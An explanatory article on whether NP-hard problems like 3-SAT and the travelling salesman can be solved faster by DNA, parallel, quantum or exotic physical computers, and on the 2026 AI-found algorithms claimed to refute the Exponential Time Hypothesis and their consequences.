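In the seven-vertex experiment Adleman mixed about 3 × 10¹³ copies of each edge strand in a test tube, and within hours they had formed a huge number of random paths. The remaining steps, which Mac Donaill (1996), in *On the Scalability of Molecular Computational Solutions to NP Problems*, sets out as a general algorithm, discarded the wrong ones:

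1. A copying reaction multiplied only the paths that began and ended at the right vertices.
2. Adleman sorted the molecules by length and kept those with 140 bases, which is seven names of 20.
3. For each vertex in turn, he used magnetic beads coated with the complement of its name to pull out the strands that contained it, and washed away the rest.
4. He checked whether any DNA was left. There was some, and it encoded the path.

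The laboratory work took about seven days for a problem that a person can solve by eye. But the molecules performed roughly 10¹⁴ joining operations in parallel, and Adleman estimated that one joule was enough for 2 × 10¹⁹ of them. That energy per operation is within a factor of 17 of Landauer's minimum at room temperature.

But the method needs at least one molecule for every candidate path, so the mass of DNA grows exponentially instead of the running time. Juris Hartmanis, one of the founders of complexity theory, calculated in 1995 that the DNA for a graph of about 200 vertices would weigh more than the Earth. A rough calculation supports this. If two edges leave each vertex, there are about 2ⁿ paths of n steps. A base weighs about 5.5 × 10⁻²⁵ kilograms, and 200 vertices need names of at least four bases. On these assumptions, the DNA outweighs the Earth from 154 vertices onwards, and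 for 200 vertices it weighs about 10¹⁴ times as much. With Adleman's 20-base names, the threshold falls only to 152 vertices.

Better laboratory methods did not change this growth. In 2002 Adleman's group solved a 3-SAT instance with 20 variables. It has about a million possible assignments, which an ordinary computer can check in well under a second.

### Where parallel computers help

Parallel machines are most useful when the total work is polynomial but large, as in weather simulation or the multiplication of large matrices. Training a neural network is another example, because no part of the calculation grows exponentially with the size of the network. Developers split each batch of training examples, and the matrix arithmetic for it, among thousands of chips. The updates to the network must still be made in sequence, because each starts from the result of the last, and very large batches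 bring diminishing returns.

Random searches for good answers to NP-hard problems also benefit. If a search has the same chance of success in every second, k independent copies running in parallel find their first solution k times sooner on average. Real solvers don't always speed up this much. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (Omanakuttan, He and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements of Sparrow, a random-search solver for satisfiability. Its speed increased in proportion to the number of processor cores on structured instances, but less than proportionally on random ones.

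The class *NC* contains the yes-or-no problems that parallel computers can solve extremely quickly, meaning that polynomially many processors can solve them in time bounded by a fixed power of log n. For instance, processors that add n numbers in pairs need about log₂ n rounds, so half a million processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor could do all the work in polynomial time.

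Whether every problem in P is also in NC is an open question. Most researchers expect that some problems in P are inherently sequential and therefore not in NC. The usual candidate is the problem of computing the output of a logic circuit, where each gate has to wait for the gates before it. This problem is P-complete, meaning that if it were in NC, all of P would be. Neither answer would help with exponential work, since NC allows only polynomially many processors.

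### Grover's search

Quantum computers seem to offer a different kind of parallelism. The state of n qubits (quantum bits) consists of 2ⁿ numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n ordinary bits. A quantum computer can put all 2ⁿ assignments of a 3-SAT instance into such a state and test them in a single operation. But a measurement returns only one string, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size. If all the amplitudes are equal, measuring the state is no better than guessing. A useful quantum algorithm has to increase the amplitudes of the right answers, which it can do because amplitudes can be negative and cancel one another.

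In 1996, Lov Grover found a way to do this for any search problem. Suppose that exactly one of N candidates is right. All the amplitudes start at 1/√N. Each round first tests every candidate and reverses the sign of the right one's amplitude. It then reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude a becomes twice the average minus a.

With four candidates, each amplitude starts at ½. If the last candidate is right, the first step changes the amplitudes to ½, ½, ½ and −½. Their average is now ¼, so reflecting them about that average gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, and a measurement is certain to return the right candidate after a single test. A larger search of N candidates takes about (π/4)√N rounds. A million candidates need about 800 rounds, compared with half a million tests on average for a classical search.

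Quantum search gains its advantage because a candidate's probability is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) explain in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that the right candidate's amplitude at first grows in proportion to the number of tests k, so its probability grows like 4k²/N, where N is the number of candidates. With k classical guesses, the probability is only k/N.

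For 3-SAT, Grover's search reduces 2ⁿ tests to about 2 to the power n/2, which doubles the number of variables that a search can handle. With the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimated for the observable universe, that number would rise from 398 to 797. Dividing the N candidates among k quantum computers reduces the elapsed time only by a factor of √k, because each computer still needs about √(N/k) tests.

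### Why the gain is only a square root

Bennett and his co-authors proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better if it can only test candidates. They proved this by considering what an algorithm does when no candidate is right.

Suppose it makes T tests. Each test is spread over the N candidates, with weights that add up to at most 1. Over the whole run the weights add up to at most T, so at least one candidate, y, receives a total of no more than T/N. Now change the problem so that y is right. If q is the weight on y in a particular test, the change moves the computer's state by a distance of at most 2√q. The later steps of a quantum computation preserve distances, so they can't magnify the difference. Adding up over T tests, the final state moves by at most

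2√(T × T/N) = 2T/√N.

The algorithm can detect that y is right only if the final state changes by at least a fixed amount. This requires T to be at least proportional to √N, and Grover's method achieves this bound.

Bennett and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't prove that quantum computers need exponential time for NP-complete problems. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, and an algorithm that analyses them might be faster than one that only tests assignments. Proving that no quantum algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time would also prove that P ≠ NP, because a quantum computer can run any classical algorithm. In his survey *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), John Watrous saw "little hope and no indication whatsoever" that NP-complete problems have enough structure of the right kind.

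Quantum algorithms can combine Grover's idea with classical algorithms that use the clauses. One such classical algorithm, by Uwe Schöning, guesses an assignment and then repeatedly changes a variable in some clause that the assignment violates. It takes about 1.334ⁿ steps for 3-SAT. *A measurement-driven quantum algorithm for SAT* (2025) reports that a quantum version takes about 1.155ⁿ steps and a refinement takes 1.144ⁿ. Quantum computers can also search a tree of T partial assignments in about √T steps, ignoring polynomial factors. These methods still take exponential time.

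### A quantum algorithm for the travelling salesman

For the TSP, applying Grover's search to the list of tours would be slower than the classical Held–Karp algorithm. For sixty cities it would take about 10⁴⁰ steps, roughly the square root of the number of tours, while Held–Karp needs 4 × 10²¹. *Quantum Speedups for Exponential-Time Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Ambainis, Balodis and colleagues, 2018) instead combined quantum search with part of the Held–Karp table.

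In its simplest form, their algorithm first uses an ordinary computer to find the shortest paths through every set of about a quarter of the cities and store their lengths in a table. There are about 1.755ⁿ such sets. A quantum search then looks for the best way to divide the tour into halves, and a second search inside it looks for the best way to divide each half into quarters, using the lengths in the table. Together, the searches take about 1.682ⁿ steps, the square root of the number of possible divisions. Building the table takes longer, so the final version stores paths through slightly smaller sets and leaves more to the search. Each part then takes about 1.728ⁿ steps.

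Their record stood for more than seven years, until Miyamoto (2026) reduced the time to 1.70961ⁿ in *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More*. His algorithm cuts the tour into four paths of unequal length. For the longest, it colours the cities red and blue at random and stores only the sets with certain numbers of each colour. This makes the table much smaller, but most colourings miss the best tour, so the algorithm uses a Grover-like procedure to reduce the number of colourings it has to try. The approach is related to Dallant and Kozma's method of restricting the table to save memory.

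If we ignore smaller factors, 10¹²⁰ steps would be enough for 398 cities at 2ⁿ, 505 at 1.728ⁿ and 515 at 1.70961ⁿ.

All these quantum algorithms assume *quantum random-access memory* (QRAM), which nobody has built at a useful scale. During the search, the computer has to use this memory to look up exponentially many table entries in a single step and receive the results in superposition. Miyamoto's algorithm requires about 1.70961ⁿ words of QRAM.

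In *QRAM* (2023), Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew examine the proposed designs. Their main concern is "active" memory, in which every lookup requires outside control of a number of components proportional to the size of the memory. According to *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), a QRAM made of ordinary quantum gates needs a number of gates roughly proportional to the number of bits it stores, and a similar argument applies to fully error-corrected QRAM. In the simple version of the TSP algorithm, if each of the 1.682ⁿ lookups involved all 1.755ⁿ table entries, the total would be about 2.95ⁿ operations, far more than Held–Karp's 2ⁿ. A "passive" memory, in which signals reach the right entries without such control, would avoid this, and Jaques and Rattew don't prove that one is impossible. The running time of 1.70961ⁿ is therefore proven only for an idealised machine, and it is unclear whether any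 real machine could achieve it.

### Why Shor's algorithm doesn't carry over

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer can factor whole numbers in polynomial time, which would break widely used encryption. No known classical algorithm does this, so one might hope for a similar speedup on the TSP.

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding the period of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for instance, it can use the remainders left when powers of 2 are divided by 15. These run 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with a period of four. Raising 2 to half the period gives 2² = 4, and the factors are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 + 1 = 5. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can put exponentially many of them into superposition and apply a Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes reinforce one another at values related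 to the period and cancel nearly everywhere else.

This works because the whole sequence repeats with a single period. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in the lengths of tours or in the assignments that satisfy a 3-SAT instance, where the right answer may look unrelated to all the others. Factoring is also probably easier than the NP-complete problems. When it is posed as a yes-or-no question (does this number have a prime factor below k?), the list of prime factors is a short certificate for either answer. No NP-complete problem is known to have short certificates for "no" answers.

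Another approach, the quantum adiabatic algorithm, starts the computer in the lowest-energy state of a simple physical system and slowly changes the system into one whose lowest-energy state encodes the best answer. If the change is slow enough, the computer stays in the lowest-energy state. How slow it has to be depends on the gap between the lowest energy and the next one. Farhi and colleagues reported encouraging early results on instances with about 20 variables. But van Dam, Mosca and Vazirani later constructed 3-SAT instances on which the gap becomes exponentially small, so the standard form of the algorithm takes exponential time. Reichardt found other instances that the algorithm solves in polynomial time, while simulated annealing, a comparable classical method, takes exponential time. But Aaronson notes that other classical algorithms solve Reichardt's instances easily.

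### Estimates for real quantum machines

A square-root speedup helps only if the problem instance is large enough to make up for slower hardware. Today's qubits make frequent errors, so designers plan to combine hundreds or thousands of physical qubits into each reliable *logical* qubit, which makes each operation slow. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that square-root speedups rarely make up for this overhead. For the problem the paper studies, searching for inputs to a hash function, classical machines are still faster and cheaper.

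Omanakuttan and colleagues, a group at the bank JPMorganChase, are more optimistic. They studied random instances of 8-SAT, which is like 3-SAT but with eight items in each clause, and chose the number of clauses so that the instances were close to the point where most become unsatisfiable. Their quantum algorithm starts with equal amplitudes for all assignments. It repeatedly shifts the phase of each amplitude according to how many clauses the assignment satisfies, and then mixes the amplitudes of assignments that differ in one variable. After many rounds, a procedure like Grover's amplifies the solutions. They compared this with Sparrow, the fastest of the classical solvers they tested, and calculated where the two would take equally long:

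| Speedup over Sparrow | Variables | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 242 | 152 million | 3 years |
| Cubic | 191 | 84 million | 65 hours |
| Quartic | 179 | 74 million | 15 hours |

A quartic speedup means that the quantum running time grows like the fourth root of Sparrow's. The result depends heavily on the higher speedups being real, and the evidence for them is extrapolated. Earlier work measured how the success rate improves over relatively few rounds, but the quartic case needs 623. The paper acknowledges that the trend may not continue and that it leaves out the overhead of moving qubits. It also limits the classical solver in the quartic case to 46 processor cores, on the grounds that these use as much power as the quantum computer's error decoding.

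They made a separate comparison with all 725,760 cores of a supercomputer in Barcelona. With a quartic speedup and no improvement in quantum hardware, the two machines would both take 65 hours on a problem with 203 variables. If Sparrow's searches ran perfectly in parallel, the break-even point would rise to 296 variables and about three weeks. Even with the quartic speedup, the quantum running time grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.03 for each added variable.

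Results for other methods vary. *Solving quadratic binary optimization problems using quantum SDP methods* (2025) tested quantum versions of semidefinite programming, a standard way to approximate solutions to hard problems. It found no sign of an advantage at realistic problem sizes, even though its estimates ignored the overhead of error correction.

The most favourable figures are for the highly structured algebraic problem of finding a polynomial that takes permitted values at as many given points as possible. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025) estimates that a machine with 800,000 physical qubits could solve certain instances in about six hours, while the known classical approach would need more than 10²³ trials. But a better classical algorithm might exist.

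Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2026), in *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry*, ruled that out for a variant of the problem. In one example, their quantum algorithm satisfies about 86 percent of the conditions on average, while no classical algorithm can reliably exceed 65 percent by any fixed margin in polynomial time. The proof assumes that an algorithm can find out which values are permitted only by checking them one at a time. The question is still open for the original problem. They note that NP-hardness results limit the quality of the answers for unrestricted versions of such problems, and that these limits would also apply to quantum computers if NP-complete problems are hard for them. Any large quantum advantage in optimisation would then have to come from special structure, which a general list of cities doesn't have.

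### Soap films, time travel and other proposals

In a 2005 paper, Aaronson asked whether any physical process could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. His first example is soap film. The Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard, is to connect a set of points with lines of the smallest total length, where the lines may also meet at extra junctions. If someone puts pegs between two glass plates and dips the plates into soapy water, the film settles into a network that connects the pegs. *P=NP*, a 2004 paper by Bringsjord and Taylor, argued that the film forms the shortest network, that a computer can simulate classical physics in polynomial time, and that P therefore equals NP.

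Aaronson tested whether soap film finds the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, using glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap. With three or four pegs it usually did, but with five to seven it often didn't. Dipping the same pegs twice could produce different networks, and some failed to connect all the pegs. Surface tension shortens the film until no small change would shorten it further, but the result need not be the shortest network overall. Protein folding has the same limitation. Natural proteins probably fold reliably because evolution selected for it, and a protein designed to encode a hard 3-SAT instance would not have gone through that selection.

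Analogue computers fail for a different reason. Arnold Schönhage showed in 1979 that a machine capable of exact arithmetic on real numbers could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. It packs exponentially many bits into a single number and processes them all in one operation. But a region can hold only a limited amount of information, at most proportional to its surface area, about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre. If the number needs 2ⁿ bits, a sphere with a radius of one metre could store it only up to n = 233, and the surface required would double each time n increased by one.

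Under relativity, a traveller could leave a computer running on Earth and move at nearly the speed of light, so that the computer runs for centuries during what is a short trip for the traveller. Gaining exponentially more computing time takes exponentially more energy, and therefore an exponentially large fuel tank. Fuel at the far end of the tank would take exponentially long to have any effect.

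Some proposals would work, but they require physics that may not exist. Quantum mechanics is linear, which prevents a quantum computer from quickly finding one right answer among 2ⁿ. Abrams and Lloyd showed that a small nonlinear term in the equations of quantum mechanics could remove this obstacle, at least on a machine that made no errors.

Time travel would also be enough. Suppose a program receives a candidate assignment, written as a number x, from the future. If x satisfies the formula, the program sends x back in time. Otherwise it sends x + 1, or zero if x was the last assignment. For history to be consistent, the number sent has to equal the number received, so if the formula has a solution, x must be one. Aaronson's later essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports that such a machine could solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer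 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. A quantum computer with a time loop could do no more than a classical computer with one.

Most of these schemes treat the problem as a black box and don't use its structure. Aaronson suggests that physicists might treat the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle, like the ban on signals faster than light, and doubt any theory that violates it. He proposes, for example, that no physical procedure can take any graph with 10⁸ vertices and determine within 10⁸⁰ seconds, with even a two-thirds chance of being right, whether 10⁷ of them are all linked to one another. He divides the principle into a physical part, that no mechanism speeds up black-box search exponentially, and a mathematical part, which includes P ≠ NP. A sufficiently fast algorithm on an ordinary computer would refute the mathematical part.

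## Has exponential time been proved necessary?

Some problems provably need exponential time. One is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess generalised to an n-by-n board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that this takes time exponential in some fixed power of n. Such results rest on a technique called diagonalisation. Suppose a fast program F could predict whether any given program will answer "yes" within 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n. From F, one could build a program D that reads the text of a program, uses F to predict what that program answers when it reads its own text, and gives the opposite answer. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what F predicted, so F can't exist. Chess positions can encode this prediction problem, so a fast program for generalised chess can't exist either.

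Nobody has a comparable proof for any NP-complete problem. In December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed P versus NP as unsolved, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). Even much weaker results have not been proved. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique* (2026) describes a natural approach, showing that a problem needs large logic circuits. A Turing machine that runs for T steps can be converted to a circuit of about T log T gates, so a lower bound on gates gives a lower bound on time. But the best general result of this kind, from 2022, shows only that an explicitly defined problem needs about 3.1 gates per bit of input. To prove an exponential lower bound, one would have to show that the number of gates grows like cⁿ.

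### Three barriers to a proof

Complexity theorists have proved that several families of methods cannot settle P versus NP. The oldest of these barriers, *relativisation*, applies to diagonalisation. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers a certain kind of question in one step. The argument about F and D only involves running programs and reversing their answers, so it still holds if every program can call the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different.

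The first oracle solves every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Certificates give no advantage with this oracle, because a computer with that much memory can try them all in turn. The second oracle holds a secret list of strings, and the problem is to decide whether any string of length n is on it. A string on the list is a short certificate for "yes", but without one a program may have to ask about all 2ⁿ strings. No proof that works with every oracle can settle whether P = NP, because P and NP are equal with the first oracle and different with the second.

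The *natural proofs* barrier concerns proofs that a function needs large circuits. A yes-or-no function of n bits can be written as a table of 2ⁿ answers. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that nearly all the known proofs find a property of such tables. A sizeable share of all functions have the property, no function with a small circuit has it, and a program can check for it in time polynomial in the size of the table.

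Such a property could also be used to break codes. Cryptographers believe that some small circuits produce tables that no fast test can distinguish from random ones. Random tables would have the property fairly often and tables from small circuits never would, so checking for it would be a fast way to distinguish them. If those circuits are as secure as most researchers expect, no proof of this kind can show that NP-complete problems need more than polynomially many gates.

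Around 1990 researchers got past relativisation by turning logical formulas into polynomials, which also have values at numbers other than 0 and 1. They replaced "not x" with 1 − x and "x and y" with xy. This let them prove theorems that fail for some oracles. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson identified a third barrier, *algebrisation*. They allowed programs to query both the oracle and a polynomial version of it. The algebraic theorems still hold under this change, but P and NP can be either equal or different depending on the oracle, so these algebraic methods are not enough to settle the question either.

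None of the barriers shows that the question is unanswerable, and a proof could avoid all three by combining methods. Ryan Williams of MIT did this in 2010 for a much weaker lower bound. He showed that an algorithm slightly faster than brute force for a class of circuits can imply that those circuits cannot solve certain problems, so progress on algorithms can lead to proofs of hardness.

Most experts think that P ≠ NP. William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled them three times, and the share who thought so rose from 61 percent in 2002 to 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. His respondents chose to take part, so they are not a random sample. They had little idea how a proof would go. "There's no road map," Michael Sipser, who spent years on the problem, told Quanta Magazine in *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

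### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Without proofs, researchers had to start from a conjecture to judge how hard a problem is. P ≠ NP is too weak for this, because it would not rule out subexponential algorithms. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the stronger *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed δ above 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in fewer than about 2 to the power δn steps. Schöning's algorithm takes about 2 to the power 0.416n steps. If ETH is true, better algorithms might lower the 0.416, but never below δ.

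The *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) is that the best possible running time for k-SAT, where each clause has up to k items, approaches the 2ⁿ of brute force as k increases. More precisely, for every ε above 0 there is a k for which k-SAT needs at least about 2 to the power (1 − ε)n steps.

Reductions extended these limits to other problems. A 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses in total can be translated into a Hamiltonian cycle problem on a graph with about s vertices, so if ETH holds, no algorithm solves Hamiltonian cycle in subexponential time. The limit is weaker for planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, because the known translation needs about s² vertices. For these graphs, ETH rules out only running times below 2^(c√n), where n is the number of vertices and c is a constant.

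ETH is stated in terms of the number of variables, n, but the translation grows with the number of clauses, which can be nearly n³ in a 3-SAT formula. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane dealt with this by *sparsification*, which splits a formula into formulas that each have only a fixed multiple of n clauses. The number of these formulas can be kept below 2 to the power ηn for any η above 0.

Hundreds of lower bounds rested on ETH in this way. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic put the number of published papers at more than 800. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, estimated that the claimed refutations would affect about 50 of his own papers. SETH also gave limits for problems in P. For example, it implied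 that no algorithm can compute the minimum number of edits needed to turn one text of length n into another in much less than n² steps.

### The claimed refutations

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced the preprint *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Within hours Anthropic announced *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which lists its AI model Claude as the author. Both companies say their models found the proof on 16 October.

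Each preprint describes an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula, for any fixed k, in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

An algorithm that can count the solutions can also decide whether there are any. The exponent is n divided by something that grows without limit, so it eventually falls below δn for every δ above 0, which contradicts ETH. The bound holds for every fixed k, so it also contradicts SETH. But the ratio of the exponent to n falls extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables and still 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's version is deterministic and needs only polynomial memory.

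Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one form of the method with three on/off switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2" and "switch 2 or switch 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules: all four with switch 2 on, and the one with only switches 1 and 3 on. To get this number by algebra, we score each rule 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not, multiply the two scores, and add the products over all eight settings.

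If the rules involved separate switches, we could count each group on its own and multiply the counts. For 100 switches in two separate groups of 50, that would mean trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Here, both rules involve switch 2. The trick is to replace switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture that depends on a number T:

(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3.

At T = 0, this is the original problem. At T = 1, the second rule becomes "switch 3 or switch 3", so the problem splits into two separate parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 good settings in total.

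For other values of T the total doesn't count anything, but it is still well defined. When switch 3 is on, the second rule's score is always 1, so these four settings contribute 3 in total. When switch 3 is off, the score is (1 − T) × switch 2, so the two settings with switch 2 on each contribute 1 − T and the other two contribute nothing. The total is 3 + 2(1 − T) = 5 − 2T, which is a straight line. Its height is 3 at T = 1, where the problem splits. If we also know its slope, −2, we can work out that its height at T = 0 is 5, which is the number we wanted.

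Large instances need many more mixtures, so the line becomes a curve of higher degree, and the algorithm must compute its height, slope and further rates of change at several values of T. The rates of change take a long time to compute because the problem splits only at the chosen value, not slightly to either side. The algorithm also can't cut all the links in a densely connected formula, so each group of variables shares a few summaries with the others, such as how many of its switches are on, and the algorithm goes through every combination of these. Smaller groups are quicker to count but require more summaries, and fewer summaries require more rates of change. Most of the sixty-page proof deals with keeping the time for all these steps well below 2ⁿ.

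This version has a slightly worse running time than the one above, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The better bound comes from a method in an appendix that combines small tables of numbers along a network instead. Dias and Lima also show that the simplest version of the curve method takes time at least 2 to the power of a constant times √n on random 3-SAT instances with more than three clauses per variable. Each cut requires a coefficient to be zero at the chosen value of T, but the coefficient is a polynomial in T that equals 1 at T = 0, so it can be zero at only a few points. Their argument doesn't cover the network method or a more refined version of the curve method, so it doesn't show that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs this much time.

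### How far the proofs have been checked

Both companies translated their proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the theorem checked for OpenAI's paper gives a slightly weaker running time than the published one, but still refutes ETH. A Lean check establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions in the file, but people still have to confirm that the file defines 3-SAT and running time correctly.

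Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to organise an independent review. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they said their involvement was not a certification and asked OpenAI for all the raw data. OpenAI agreed to publish it and to pay for a conference. Critics faulted the arrangement because OpenAI had chosen the experts itself. A panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies the day before not to appoint reviewers in advance, since this gives some researchers earlier access than others.

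The reviewers don't seem to have published a verdict by early December 2026. Among papers that build on the result, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) calls ETH refuted, while Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* still writes "if the reported bounds hold". Two separate preprints and a machine-checked proof make a fundamental error unlikely, but the experts have not yet ruled one out.

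Williams, who had doubted ETH for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). But Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, and he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. According to a second-hand account, an explanation by Claude reproduced in Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough*, Williams also thinks that computer scientists should now take P = NP more seriously, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still considers it unlikely. A 3-SAT algorithm that is only just subexponential remains very far from a polynomial one.

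### How large an instance would have to be

OpenAI's preprint doesn't say how large the constant in its exponent is. If we call it C, the bound is better than brute force only when C log log n / √log n is less than 1. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables this takes, both in general and for formulas of *bounded density*, where the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables and the log log n disappears:

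| C | Variables needed, general bound | Variables needed, bounded density |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³² | 55 |
| 3 | 10¹²⁶ | 8,100 |
| 5 | 10⁵⁵⁶ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 10³⁵¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

They then worked through the proof of the better bound to find its constants. For n variables and m clauses at bounded density, the running time the bound guarantees is worse than 2ⁿ unless log₂(n + m) exceeds about 10⁹. For random 3-SAT instances near the point where most become unsatisfiable, log₂ n has to exceed 5 × 10¹¹, which corresponds to a C of about 600,000.

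No computer could store such a formula, which has n + m variables and clauses, although the number n + m itself, with a billion binary digits, would fill only about 125 megabytes. Even if a formula filled the universe's entire memory, which Lloyd estimates at 10⁹⁰ bits, log₂(n + m) would be at most about 299. The proof therefore guarantees no gain over brute force on any bounded-density formula that could be written down. Schöning's algorithm and similar exponential methods have much better guarantees on all such formulas.

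These figures are what the proof guarantees, and the algorithm could be faster. First proofs often have poor constants, which later versions could reduce. But nobody has yet shown that the new method speeds up any realistic instance.

### What replaces the hypothesis

A weaker conjecture is unaffected. In 1990, nine years before ETH, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt suggested measuring a problem's difficulty by its *power index*. This is the smallest α for which algorithms can solve instances of length L in time 2 to the power L^α, or with an exponent of L as close to α as one likes. Their *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH) is that satisfiability, with clauses of any length, has a power index of 1, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in time 2 to the power L^0.99, or with any other fixed exponent of L below 1.

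The new algorithms are consistent with SH, because they divide the exponent by roughly √log n, which every fixed power of n, even n^0.001, eventually outgrows. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proves that SH is equivalent to "Weak ETH", the hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in time 2 to the power n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε above 0. Several researchers proposed Weak ETH after the October announcements. The proof of equivalence requires a sharper form of sparsification, because even 2 to the power ηn pieces would now be too many.

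Under SH, most of the lower bounds based on ETH survive in slightly weaker form. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of size L = s^b, SH rules out running times of 2^(L^(1/b−ε)) for any ε > 0. For vertex cover and 3-colouring, where b is 1, ETH excludes every subexponential running time, while SH excludes only running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)).

Distinctions between exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor are lost. Suppose a graph's vertices are arranged in k rows of k, and we want to choose one from each row so that all the chosen vertices are linked to one another. Trying every choice takes k^k steps, or 2^(k log₂ k). ETH implied that no algorithm could reduce the exponent to one that grows more slowly than k log k. SH is too weak to separate k log k from k. Stefan Szeider has proposed adopting the old limit for this problem as a separate hypothesis. Molter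 instead derives many of the lost bounds from an older assumption, that no algorithm can find k mutually linked vertices in a graph of n vertices in time bounded by some function of k times a fixed power of n.

A version of SETH also remains open. It conjectures that satisfiability takes nearly 2ⁿ steps when clauses can be any length. The new algorithms do not refute it because they require a fixed limit on clause length. However, without a suitable form of sparsification for long clauses, this conjecture has few implications for other problems.

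SH is unproven, and a proof of it would also prove that P ≠ NP. It has been open for 36 years, but that is weaker evidence for it than it would have been before the autumn of 2026. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* reports that AI-assisted algorithms refuted several other central hypotheses within weeks. One was that deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams reduced that to about n^1.9992. Brunner and colleagues have already discussed which weaker hypotheses could replace SH if it is refuted.

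### What this means for the travelling salesman

Algorithms can solve the TSP in subexponential time if the cities are points in the plane and the distances are straight lines. The shortest tour then never crosses itself, which makes it possible to find a closed curve that has a good share of the cities on each side and crosses the tour only about √n times. An algorithm tries the possible crossings and solves the inside and the outside separately, dividing each in the same way. If each part has at most two-thirds of the cities, the exponent at each level is at most √(2/3), or about 0.82, times the previous one, so the exponents add up to at most a fixed multiple of √n. Early versions took about n^O(√n) steps. In 2018, Mark de Berg, Hans Bodlaender and two colleagues reduced this to 2^O(√n).

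Under ETH, this was the best possible running time for tours in the plane, apart from the constant in the exponent. Under SH, it still can't be improved to 2 to the power n^(0.5−ε), so refuting ETH hardly changes what is known about these tours. In three dimensions, the corresponding exponent is n^(2/3).

For the general TSP, where the distances can be any numbers, the best classical running time is still roughly the 2ⁿ of Held–Karp. For Hamiltonian cycle on undirected graphs, Andreas Björklund found a randomised algorithm in 2010 that takes about 1.657ⁿ steps. ETH used to imply that neither problem has a subexponential algorithm, but SH does not.

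One might hope to translate these problems into 3-SAT and use the new algorithms, as this works for some other NP-complete problems. In *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set*, Chen, Jiang and Zhu (2026) do this for one of Karp's original 21 problems, where the task is to choose some of r elements so that each set on a given list contains exactly one chosen element. They turn it into two 3-SAT counting problems with at most 2r variables each, and subtract one count from the other to get the number of solutions. This takes subexponential time in r, whereas the previous best algorithm for deciding whether a solution exists took about 1.1674^r steps.

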